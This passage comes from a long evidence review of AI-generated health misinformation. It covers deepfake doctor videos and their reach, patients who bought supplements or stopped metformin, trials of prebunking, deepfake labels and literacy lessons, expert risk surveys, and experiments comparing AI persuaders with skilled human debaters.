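TikTok's complaint about accuracy also has some merit. Hallam studied the top results for a few searches, but many people watch whatever TikTok recommends without searching. The Next Web describes the sample as the most-viewed health videos on the platform, which is broader than what Hallam collected. Hallam also didn't check whether the advice was false. Its 40% figure measures how often AI appears in these search results. The share containing health misinformation could be much lower, or it could be higher, since people also give bad advice without AI.

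Across all subjects, the videos with signs of AI averaged 7,856 shares, 9% more than the others. Hallam treats this as a warning that AI advice may be spreading further. However, the same videos had 36% fewer likes and 37% fewer comments, and a few very popular ones could have produced the small difference in shares. Hallam also compared AI videos only with other videos, so the figures don't show whether a false claim reaches more people as video than as text.

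### From views to people

According to The Next Web, the top AI-generated videos in Hallam's study averaged 2.5 million views. The table compares this and other figures with the *Chicago Tribune* headline. The last column shows how much stronger a false vaccine video's effect per view would have to be, at each audience size, to do as much harm as the headline.

| Content | Views | Effect per view needed to match the headline |
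|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Tribune* headline, Facebook | 54.9 million | 1 |
| Two fake-doctor videos from one TikTok account | over 14 million | up to 4 times |
| Top AI videos in Hallam's study, on average | 2.5 million | 22 times |
| Fake Taylor-Robinson on "thermometer leg", TikTok | over 365,000 | up to 150 times |
| Invented doctor on fruit and cancer, Facebook | over 19,000 | up to 2,900 times |

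The comparison is rough because a platform may count link views and video views differently, and because it matches individual videos against the most viewed of more than 13,000 links. AI may increase reach mainly by letting one person publish a great many videos. Bitdefender found over 1,000 deepfake health videos on Meta's platforms in three months. If each had as many views as the one about fruit and cancer, together they would have had 19 million views. But AI also makes articles and posts easy to produce, so it could increase the reach of false text as well.

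Most views do not represent a person who took in the whole message. In the vaccination campaign by Ho and colleagues, only 3 to 5% of American plays reached the halfway mark. The fake Taylor-Robinson recommended a probiotic at the end of his talk. If people watched it the same way, fewer than 20,000 of the 365,000 views would have got even halfway through the talk. TikTok users may well have watched for longer, since Ho and colleagues' videos were adverts. There are also fewer viewers than views, because some people watch a video more than once.

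Follower counts are even less informative. The 81.5 million followers in the Maldita.es investigation average about 350,000 per account, but this total counts someone who follows ten of the accounts ten times. Some people may also have followed an account for another reason. Science Feedback notes that accounts with large followings are valuable and that buyers can use them for other purposes.

Reactions are better evidence of what people made of a video. Full Fact counted 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks on the "thermometer leg" video. One person wrote "OMG that's so me". Another said the products sounded good but expensive, which suggests they believed the advice but were put off by the price. Under the video about fruit and cancer, many comments read "NATURAL", the word the fake doctor had asked viewers to type to receive an ebook. Typing it is a small action in response to a false health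 claim, but some of the comments may come from fake accounts, and asking for a free ebook takes little effort.

A video can also make money from views without persuading anybody. Most of the accounts that Science Feedback found did not openly sell anything. TikTok pays creators in some countries if they have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past month, and their videos last more than a minute. Several of the accounts had many times the required number of followers. The large number of fake doctors is therefore poor evidence that they change behaviour.

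View counts can also underestimate reach. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of American physicians in which 85% named social media as a source of medical misinformation and 74% named word of mouth. If someone watches a fake doctor and repeats the advice to a friend, the claim reaches a person who never saw the video. The friend hears an ordinary spoken rumour, and their trust in it depends more on who passes it on than on how realistic the video was.

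### Purchases and stopped treatment

Some victims of medical deepfakes have told doctors and journalists what they did after watching one, which laboratory studies have not recorded. In the best-documented case, a fake Facebook video from late 2024 showed Jonathan Shaw, deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, endorsing Glyco Balance, a supplement that supposedly treated diabetes. Misbar's *Deepfake and Health Fraud* (2024) reports that a 79-year-old patient called Michael spent $340 on it, and that some patients gave up proven medicines.

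Shaw told InSight+ (2025) that his institute received dozens of calls and spent more than $10,000 of staff time on the problem. He said Facebook has no list of people with diabetes, but its algorithm "seemed to find them". A patient he had treated for years mentioned during a consultation that he had seen a video of Shaw attacking metformin, one of the main drugs for type 2 diabetes, and asked why Shaw kept prescribing it. The patient evidently thought the video was real even though he knew Shaw well, and he was unusually well placed to find out the truth.

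In New Zealand, fake videos showed a Dr Murphy promoting diabetes cures and weight-loss products. She told Health NZ that people had told her they had stopped taking their diabetes medication and sent money for alternatives because they thought she had recommended them.

An American case is less well sourced. *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, retells an interview with Beth Holland, who has lipedema, a painful disorder of fat tissue. She said she paid $300 for a useless cream advertised by a deepfake of her own doctor. Her credit card company later treated the charge as fraud and refunded it.

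These reports describe what people did when they were ill and spending their own money. When patients say they stopped a drug because they believed their doctor had told them to, the fake probably influenced them. Memory and embarrassment may affect their accounts, but it would be hard to argue that nobody changes their behaviour after seeing a medical deepfake.

The cases do not show how often it happens. Shaw does not know how many people saw the video, so the dozens of calls could have come from an audience of ten thousand or of several million. The callers also do not represent everyone in the audience, because people who recognised the fake had less reason to phone, and people who bought the product and felt foolish may have told no one.

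Impersonations of real doctors are also more likely to come to light. Victims in Australia and New Zealand could contact the real doctor, who could then alert the press, but someone who buys a supplement from an invented doctor such as "Dr Alejandro Gómez" has nobody to contact. Invented doctors and anonymous written adverts may therefore lead to many undocumented purchases.

The harm reported in these cases is lost money and interrupted treatment. Stopping metformin can lead to serious complications, but these usually take years to develop, and doctors would struggle to trace them to one video. Physicians' opinions don't establish that link either. In the survey that TechTarget describes, 49% of physicians said that medical misinformation can contribute to patients not following their treatment, but this opinion covers misinformation in every format and isn't confirmed by patient records.

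### The same supplement in text and video

Glyco Balance is a rare example of what text can do, because its sellers used a fake article before the video of Shaw appeared. They used the name of a well-known figure in Australian health to tell people with diabetes to stop taking metformin and buy the supplement. That person wrote a first-person account for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. According to the account, a man called David believed the article and stopped his medication. "You're a well-known figure in the health service", he told the writer. "Why would I not believe you?" The later video of Shaw made similar claims.

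A written article with a trusted name on it was enough to make David stop taking a prescribed drug, without a deepfake video. This fits the argument that much of a deepfake's power may come from the authority of the person it imitates. One reader and a handful of viewers are too few to show which version worked better per person. The sellers may have switched to video because it sold more, because Facebook showed it to more people, or because someone had exposed the article.

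Even the Shaw campaign combined video with text. According to an ABC Science report in the AI Incident Database, when Shaw clicked on the fake advert, it took him to a transcript of an interview he had never given. In it he appeared to say that his institute had developed the supplement with government money and that metformin was dangerous. A buyer might have noticed the advert because of the moving face and then been convinced by the transcript. In that case, the video would account for the reach in the formula, and the text for much of the effect.

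Sellers could probably separate the two. Links in some supplement promotions include a referral code, which shows where each customer came from so the seller can pay whoever sent them. Full Fact asked Wellness Nest, the company whose probiotic the fake Taylor-Robinson recommended, whether links from the deepfake accounts had produced any sales. The company said it had no connection with the accounts but did not answer the question.

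A researcher could calculate purchases per person reached from the sales figures for video and text adverts for the same product and the number of people who saw each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people see each advert, and 300 buy after the video and 200 after the text. The video would seem to be 50% more effective. But if Facebook had shown the video to more people with diabetes, that could explain the whole difference. For a fair comparison, the platform would have to choose at random who saw which advert.

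## Whether prebunking, warnings and corrections help

Before people see something like the Tam video, a health agency can warn them about the false claim or about the tricks used to spread such claims. Researchers call this prebunking. A platform can label the video as a deepfake while people watch it, and a doctor or fact-checker can correct the claim afterwards. Prebunking helps only if people remember it when they see the video. Someone has to identify the fake before a platform can label it, and a correction has to reach the people who saw the video.

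### How prebunking works and how long it lasts

Prebunking is also called psychological inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ. It starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead you, followed by a weakened example of the misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it, so that you can answer the argument when you meet it later. Some prebunks deal with a single claim, such as the one about clots. Others teach people to recognise a technique used to support many claims, such as frightening language or a fake expert. People may read or watch the material, or play a game in which they invent misleading posts themselves.

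The best-known prebunking game is *Bad News*, which covers six misinformation techniques. Its first evaluation had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a control group in an experiment with 196 people, and found that players became better at spotting the techniques than people who played an unrelated game.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how quickly such gains fade. They ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in total, testing prebunking by text, the *Bad News* game and a short video. Some participants also got a booster, a second session eight or nine days after the first. The table gives standardised effects relative to people who had no prebunking.

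| Prebunk | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In the text experiment, participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Some then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and their average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. Among people who read the prebunk before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%. Because it rose, they must have learned something about the consensus from the prebunk, so the effect of 0.74 combines that learning with protection from the petition.

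About half of that effect was gone within eight days. Maertens and colleagues found that how much people remembered of the prebunk best predicted how well it still worked, and that motivation to resist misinformation mattered less. The results of the video boosters fit this explanation. Reminding people how emotional language works gave an effect of 0.44 at 29 days, while reminding them only that misinformation is a threat gave 0.26, barely more than no booster (0.23). The gap between the first booster and no booster is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. For the text, the gain from repeating the message was not statistically significant.

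The paper's abstract says the video's effect can last a month, but its discussion says the effect lost significance within two weeks. The result at 29 days, from an experiment with 2,220 people, supports the abstract.

Follow-up surveys may prolong the effect of prebunking. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes earlier research on a misinformation game whose benefits wore off after two months, but lasted for three when the researchers kept testing the players. People who see a prebunking advert on YouTube get no such tests. The review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reports that few studies can pinpoint when the effects fade, because most have measured them only at isolated points. It also notes that the field depends heavily on Western participants recruited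 online.

Video prebunks have reached large audiences. More than 5 million American YouTube users saw adverts like those Maertens and colleagues tested, and a German campaign had over 42 million views. But participants in the five video experiments judged whether social media posts were manipulative. None of the experiments tested whether prebunking made people less likely to be fooled by a deepfake.

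### Prebunking against vaccine misinformation

*Bad Vaxx* is a vaccine version of the game. Players meet four characters who each use a different technique. Ann McDotal, for example, tells emotional stories, and Dr. Forge is a fake expert. The player fights the characters in one version and joins them as an apprentice in the other. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials of both versions with 2,326 Americans.

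People who had played either version of the game rated manipulative posts about vaccines as more manipulative than the control group did. Across the three trials, the standardised effects were 0.33 for fighting the characters and 0.29 for joining them. A game that made people distrust everything would also raise these ratings, but players did not become significantly more suspicious of ordinary posts about vaccines.

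The results for sharing are weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the largest trial, with 1,079 people, those who fought the characters became more discriminating about what they would share, but mostly because they were about half a point more willing to share ordinary posts. Their willingness to share manipulative posts fell by only 0.09 points, and the fall was not significant on its own in any of the three trials.

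Results for a second game, *Cranky Uncle – Vaccine*, were less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 198 people to play an Arabic version or watch a video about climate change. They found no significant difference between the groups in attitudes to vaccines, recognition of misinformation or trust in institutions, either straight afterwards or three weeks later.

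This was the game's first randomised trial. Earlier evaluations in Uganda, Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda found better attitudes and stronger intentions to vaccinate after people played, but they compared the same players before and after, so some of the improvement may be due to players giving polite answers.

The Australian trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because Vasiliadis and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 10 points on a 100-point scale of vaccine attitudes. That is a standardised effect of about 0.56, much larger than any *Bad Vaxx* achieved. Many players also gave up, and only 73 of the 100 people assigned the game answered the questions straight afterwards, compared with 93 of the 98 assigned the video. These volunteers were paid, so the dropout rate will probably be even higher among people who come across the game online.

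Neither team measured vaccine uptake. The closest measure was intentions, in the African evaluations, but Swedish vaccination records show that fewer people get vaccinated than say they intend to. So there is fair evidence that prebunking helps people recognise manipulative posts about vaccines, but these trials provide no evidence that it gets more people vaccinated.

It is also unclear how much a lesson on fake experts would help against the Tam video. Learning to check an expert's qualifications could protect someone from an invented doctor on Facebook, but Tam's qualifications are genuine, so checking them wouldn't reveal the fake. It might help more to warn people in advance that supplement sellers are using fake videos of well-known health officials, and that these officials never endorse products.

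### Labels on deepfakes

Clark and Lewandowsky found that many viewers can't disregard a deepfake video even when they accept a label saying it is fake. This contradicts the assumption behind the European Union's AI Act, which requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, in April 2023, shows how much a label does help.

It used the fake and genuine versions of the bribery confession. Before the video, some participants saw a specific warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake. Others saw only a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many concluded from the video that the official was guilty.

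| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% among people who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so most of these percentages could be off by 10 to 17 points. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect on average ratings of guilt. In the later experiment with the vegan influencer, a specific warning cut the share who believed the confession from 88% to 56%.

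In the second experiment, 28 of the 34 people who saw the deepfake with the specific warning agreed that it was fake. When they explained why, 20 mentioned something about the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. The warning may therefore work partly by making people look for flaws, in which case it will work less well as the flaws disappear. The results with the influencer are consistent with this. That video was fully generated with newer software, and only 30 of the 50 people told it was a deepfake believed it was.

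Spearing and colleagues tried to make the warning more effective by also undermining the speaker. In their first experiment, the fake witness to the hit-and-run accident spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. They expected prejudice against foreign accents to make the Indian-accented version less convincing to British participants, but it was more convincing. The researchers suggest that British listeners may be better at noticing flaws in a synthetic voice when its accent is familiar. If so, people who get health advice in a second language, or from doctors with unfamiliar accents, may be easier to fool. The warning reduced belief in the accusation by similar amounts for both accents but did not eliminate it for either.

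In the second experiment, some participants got the warning and also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The video still had about half the effect on them that it had on people who got no warning and heard that she was a respected GP. The warning made more difference when the witness was described as a GP, probably because the discredited witness had less influence to begin with.

This is mildly good news for trusted figures like Tam, since a label seems to help most where the speaker is most influential. Attacking Tam's credibility would be a poor way to defend her anyway, because she never said the words and people who came to distrust her would also distrust her real advice.

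Psychologists have found for decades that people keep using information after learning that it is false, a pattern called the continued influence effect. Most of that research used written material, so the influence that deepfakes retain after being labelled is not unique to video. The deepfake experiments had no text group, so they cannot show whether the influence lasts longer after a video than after text.

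One explanation for the effect is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. When the warning discredited the witness to the hit-and-run accident, participants had nobody else to blame. Correcting the clot claim leaves a similar gap, because embalmers really do find clots. A correction could explain what else causes the clots, which a label that says only "deepfake" does not. These experiments did not test whether an alternative explanation makes a deepfake label work better.

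### The same warning for text, audio and video

If people trust video more than text, warnings might work less well against video. Lussier-Daigneault (2025) tested this with 553 Canadians and Americans in *The Effectiveness of Warnings on Multimodal Disinformation*, a master's thesis at HEC Montréal. Participants watched, heard or read a two-minute message that misleadingly presents rising carbon dioxide as good for the planet. Half first saw a warning that the content might contain false or misleading information. Everyone then rated the message's credibility on a seven-point scale.

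| Format | No warning | Warning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.29 | 3.84 | 0.45 |
| Audio | 4.43 | 3.73 | 0.70 |
| Text | 4.03 | 3.36 | 0.67 |

The warning lowered credibility overall, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between formats. However, the estimates are rough because each group had only about 92 people. Credibility fell 0.22 points more for text than for video (95% interval about −0.5 to +1.0), so the warning could have been half as effective for video as for text, or somewhat more effective for video.

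Without a warning, people found the video only slightly more credible than the text, and format made no significant difference to credibility overall. The political experiments also found no general advantage for video. But this video used stock footage and charts with a narrator's voice. It was not a deepfake and featured no trusted person, so we can't conclude from it whether a warning works when the speaker is a trusted authority like Tam.

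The warning lowered people's willingness to react to, share or comment on the video and the audio, but hardly changed it for the text (2.88 without the warning and 2.85 with it). This difference between formats was not quite significant either (p = .07). If it is real, a warning might reduce the spread of false videos more than that of false text posts.

### Teaching people to recognise fakes

Platforms can label only the fakes they have found, so another approach is to teach people to spot them. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons and tested people on still images rather than video. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. Everyone, including a control group that got no lesson, judged 10 synthetic images and 5 real photographs.

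The first lesson used text to describe common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers, missing shadows and unreadable signs. The second added a picture of each error. The third turned the pictures into a game, the fourth let people practise and told them whether they were right, and the fifth explained how image generators work.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real photographs recognised | Average of the two |
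|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 73.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 74.2% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved the recognition of fakes. Tips with pictures did best, raising it by 13 percentage points, but the people who got them also recognised fewer of the real photographs. The average of the two scores rose by only about 4.5 points. Part of the improvement on fakes probably came from a greater readiness to call any image fake.

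The data from Geissler and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. They had decided in advance that a difference of up to 5 points would be too small to matter, but they could not rule out a larger one. For tips with pictures, the interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points on real photographs to a loss of 9.2.

Two weeks later, people given either set of tips recognised about 68% of the fakes, compared with 64% in the control group. The difference was no longer significant, but with around 130 to 145 people left in each of these groups, the follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting gain of several points.

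Tips about spotting merged fingers will also become less useful, because newer systems make fewer such errors, and no training can help people find flaws in a clip that has none. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, participants could not tell the best system's clips from real footage.

Longer training may have more lasting effects. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* cites two field trials of media literacy teaching in India. An hour of in-person training had no effect, but a classroom course lasting months still had an effect on rural teenagers four months later.

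### The cost to genuine video

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning also reduced the share of people who relied on the genuine confession from 89.7% to 82.1%, and it significantly lowered their ratings of the official's guilt. But it did not make people more likely to say that the video they saw was a deepfake, whether it was or not. The warning seems to have left them with a vague doubt about both genuine and fake videos.

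Whether a generic warning does more good than harm depends on how common deepfakes are. In the experiment, the warning prevented about 24 false conclusions for every 100 people who saw the deepfake, and about 8 correct ones for every 100 who saw the genuine video. Suppose that 5 of every 100 health videos someone sees are deepfakes. At those rates, the warning would prevent about one false conclusion and about seven correct ones. The two numbers would be equal only if roughly a quarter of the videos were fake. The rates come from small groups and a story about a bribe, so the break-even point could be well above or below a quarter. But because most videos are genuine, a warning shown with all of them needs to prevent false conclusions at a much higher rate than correct ones.

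Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings. Specific warnings reduce trust in genuine videos less than generic ones do if the platform applies them correctly, but more if it labels a genuine video as fake. Only 65.8% of people relied on a real videotaped confession after the researchers told them it was fake. The seller of a bogus cure could exploit this effect by claiming that a real doctor's warning about the product is a deepfake.

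Specific labels can also raise or lower people's trust in unlabelled material. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which people assumed unlabelled posts were accurate because others had labels. In their own experiment, the deepfake warning made people trust the separate introduction to the witness less, although nobody had said the introduction was fake.

Deepfakes may erode trust even when people haven't been warned about them, by leaving them unsure what to believe. In a British experiment, 2,005 adults watched one of three versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. The full version ends by revealing that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice, and the two shorter versions leave this out. When asked whether Obama had ever said such a thing, about 15% to 17% of each group said yes. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a shortened version said they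 didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full one. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

The effect on trust in the news was tiny, though this result is often taken as evidence that deepfakes destroy it. The shortened clips lowered trust by 0.015 points on a four-point scale through added uncertainty, and their total effect was indistinguishable from zero. The link between uncertainty and trust is also only a correlation, and we cannot tell from this experiment how much uncertainty the deepfake caused, because no group saw an unrelated video. There is better support for the finding that a deepfake leaves people unsure more often than it deceives them.

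Being unsure about health advice can do as much damage as being wrong. Someone who doesn't know whether Obama insulted Trump has nothing to decide, but someone unsure whether to believe a video about a vaccine still has to choose whether to book an appointment, and the easiest response to doubt is to wait. A real video of Tam recommending a vaccine could therefore lose some of its effect, even among people who have never believed a fake one. None of these experiments used genuine medical advice, so the size of that loss is unknown.

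Doctors could reduce the problem by giving viewers a reason to trust a video beyond the footage itself. In the UCLA flu trial, patients received their own doctor's video through the health system's online portal, where a stranger could not easily have posted a fake. The *Bad Vaxx* results also suggest that people can become more sceptical without distrusting everything, since those who had learned specific manipulation techniques became more suspicious only of posts that used them.

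### Corrections, including synthetic ones

Correcting a false claim usually reduces belief in it without undoing all the damage, as with the fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, but some corrections have worked completely. In an experiment described by Spearing and colleagues, people read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them that AI makes mistakes had no effect by itself, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated the article's influence on their reasoning.

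Researchers have not settled whether it is better to prebunk a claim or correct it afterwards. In practice, the choice often depends on what the health agency knows, because it can prebunk only the claims it expects, whereas it can tailor a correction to what people have heard. There is some evidence that corrections can affect behaviour. The paper on women's health videos cites a trial in which WhatsApp messages from a trusted civil society organisation raised knowledge and changed what people did.

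Format may matter for corrections as well. Geissler and colleagues mention research in which a video fact-check corrected false beliefs better than a written one. If that holds generally, video can help fact-checkers as well as people who spread misinformation, and synthetic video is cheap for both to produce.

Some researchers have used deepfakes to correct false beliefs. In *Lessons learned*, a newsletter from Harvard's school of public health, Scherer describes an experiment in which 1,346 people watched one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he retracted false statements about wind energy, one seriously, one with biting satire and one with gentler humour. The fourth was a real video of him discussing government spending. All three deepfakes reduced false beliefs about wind energy compared with the real video, although nearly 80% of participants recognised them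 as fake. The gentler humour worked best among people who liked Trump.

The real video never mentioned wind energy, so the same retraction in writing might have worked as well. Scherer gives no effect sizes and describes no follow-up, so the benefit may have been small or brief. The finding fits those of Clark and Lewandowsky, since people again took in the content of a video they knew to be fake. If a health agency faked a real person's words, even to say something true, it would teach the public that its videos can't be trusted.

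The AI videos on women's health avoid that problem because the presenter does not impersonate anyone. She tells viewers at the start that she is an artificial health assistant. About half of the women who watched still said afterwards that she was a real person, which suggests that viewers can easily miss or forget a single disclosure at the start of a 12-minute video.

The researchers tested the women again two and three weeks later, and the gains had lasted. At three weeks, women who saw the presenter from their own community scored 0.14 points higher than before the video, compared with 0.07 points for women who saw the neutral presenter. Most of the extra benefit from the matched presenter was on beliefs that families and neighbours enforce, such as that infertility is always the woman's fault. She had little advantage on gaps in medical knowledge, including what vaccines do.

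The paper's headline figure, a 30% reduction in false beliefs, makes the evidence that the videos caused these gains look stronger than it is. The figure compares women who had watched the matched presenter with a control group that saw no video. The two groups differed by 0.285 points after the video, but 0.164 points of that gap existed before anyone watched a video. The control group also answered the questions only once, whereas women in the video groups answered them up to four times. Those women might have improved somewhat without a video, by thinking the questions over or discussing them with each other.

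The videos' advantage was smaller on differently worded questions that the women had not answered before, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each woman's initial score. The women may have learned the right answers to particular questions more than they changed their minds about the underlying claims.

The comparison between the two presenters is more reliable, because both groups watched a video with the same script and answered the same questions. But the matched presenter's advantage disappeared at two weeks and returned at three, which is hard to explain except by chance or noisy measurement. The researchers did not record what the women did about their health. They suggest that a future study track the women through immunisation and antenatal care records, which would show a change in behaviour.

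## How well claims about AI persuasion risk are supported

How much health agencies and platforms should spend on prebunking, labels and corrections depends on how much harm AI persuasion does. Public warnings often fail to distinguish the claims that AI fakes look real, that AI argues persuasively, and that AI changes behaviour across a population. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, viewers may all reject the claim made in a flawless deepfake, and a chatbot that persuades most people it talks to will change little behaviour across a population if hardly anyone discusses health with it.

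### The evidence each claim needs

To support the claim that fakes look real, researchers need recognition tests that include genuine clips as well as fakes. To support the claim that AI argues persuasively, they need a randomised comparison of what people believe after receiving an AI's message, a human's message or an unrelated one.

The claim about a population needs much more evidence. Researchers would have to know how many people see the message in ordinary life, how much it changes their behaviour and how long the change lasts. They would also have to know what those people would have seen otherwise, since an AI video that replaces an equally false article does no extra harm.

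None of these claims is about format. AI can produce text as easily as video, so a study can show that AI persuades people without showing that a deepfake of Theresa Tam persuades them more than a written post does.

In *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, Singh and Jagolinzer (2026) move quickly from a claim about deepfakes to a claim about whole societies. They first write that deepfakes have "crossed a critical threshold" in how realistic they are and how easy they are to make, because the old glitches have gone and anyone with a smartphone can make one. They also call today's information disorder "a destabilizing systemic force".

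The recognition study by Shykula and colleagues partly supports the claim about realism, since clips from the best system passed for real footage but clips from some other systems did not. Singh and Jagolinzer offer examples for the claim about societies. Shortly before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed one candidate withdrawing, and in the Netherlands people used about 400 synthetic images to attack political opponents. These examples show that people make and spread fakes. The Irish candidate still won, so the video did not decide the result, though it may have lost the candidate some votes.

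### What experts fear

*Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a survey of 54 specialists, who rated how threatening they found AI-generated text, images, audio and video on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated each format in general and then for politics, health, finance and social issues.

| Format | Threat overall | Threat in health |
|---|---|---|
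| Video | 6.19 | 5.13 |
| Audio | 5.91 | 5.02 |
| Images | 5.74 | 5.13 |
| Text | 5.57 | 5.80 |

Video was rated highest overall, but text was rated highest in health. Loth and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. The intervals around the four health ratings overlap, though there could still be a real difference. The same people rated all four formats, so comparing each person's ratings of text and video would have been more precise, but the researchers did not do this.

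The general rating for video probably reflects worries about elections. Respondents gave video 6.31 for politics, 6.00 for social issues, 5.13 for health and no more than 5.65 for finance. The average of those four is at most 5.77, well below the 6.19 they gave video in general. When asked to name the most urgent risks, 78% chose election interference by deepfake video. The 6.19 therefore seems to be poor support for fears about fake doctors.

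Only about 12% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and those already worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. AI researchers and developers were the largest group, at 39% of respondents. None of the seven professional categories was medicine or public health, although a few respondents may have come from those fields.

Even a perfect sample of experts would give only their judgement. The respondents had no measurements of whether AI text has lowered vaccine uptake, so a rating of 5.80 does not show that it has. It is also unclear what they meant by "threatening". Loth and colleagues suggest that text scored highest in health because health misinformation reaches people mainly in writing. If so, respondents were judging reach as well as persuasiveness, and they may well think that a fake video persuades each viewer more than a false post does.

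### What official bodies say

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks misinformation and disinformation second among the world's risks over the next two years and fourth over the next ten. The ranking comes from a survey of over 1,300 leaders and experts, so it too reflects their judgement. It covers false information on every subject and in every format, including lies that people write without AI. Respondents ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th out of 33 over two years, although the Forum notes that some may have counted AI under other risks, such as misinformation.

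In a later chapter, the World Economic Forum claims that deepfakes have begun to have "a greater influence on politics and electoral processes". Its evidence is a list of countries where fabricated content circulated during elections, and a survey finding that 87% of people in the United Kingdom worry about deepfakes affecting results. This shows that voters could have seen fakes and that people are concerned, but not that a deepfake changed anyone's vote.

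The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, is more careful and treats realism, persuasion and real-world effects separately. Some of its statements are better supported than others.

The review states that AI-generated content has become harder to distinguish from real media. In one study it cites, people mistook AI text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Each figure comes from a single point in time, so neither can show a change, and the review does not say how often people recognised genuine speakers. The statement is probably still right, because Shykula and colleagues found that the same people were clearly worse at detecting newer fakes than older ones. The review also says that material combining video, audio and text seems easier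 to detect than text or audio alone, which agrees with Groh and colleagues' findings on political speeches.

The review concludes that AI is often at least as persuasive as people who are not experts. It lists seven experiments, three of which compared AI with humans. AI-written messages on policy moved opinion by 9 percentage points and human-written ones by 8. In conversations about trivia questions, the figures were 17 for AI and 9 for humans, and for political propaganda they were 21 for AI and 23 for real propaganda. The conclusion fits these results. But the AI communicated in writing in all three experiments, so they are not evidence that synthetic video persuades.

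The review finds "limited systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation is currently widespread or effective". It notes that AI companies investigating influence campaigns that used their systems found little sign that people shared the material. It also cites an estimate that AI generated only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

Both facts are less reassuring than they sound. Companies can investigate only the campaigns they detect, and fakes that nobody recognises don't get flagged. Flagged posts are also a poor sample of harmful content, since Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged links did most of the damage to vaccination intentions. The review's wording allows for this, because it reports limited evidence of an effect, which is different from evidence that the effect is limited. People who quote the sentence may confuse the two.

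### AI against debaters and canvassers

The review appeared before the most demanding test of AI as a persuader, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team that ran the petition study, joined by some additional members, compared AI models with increasingly skilled people in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 participants.

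In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

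| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

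The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under this limit, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, so the number of claims may explain the AI's advantage. But the limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

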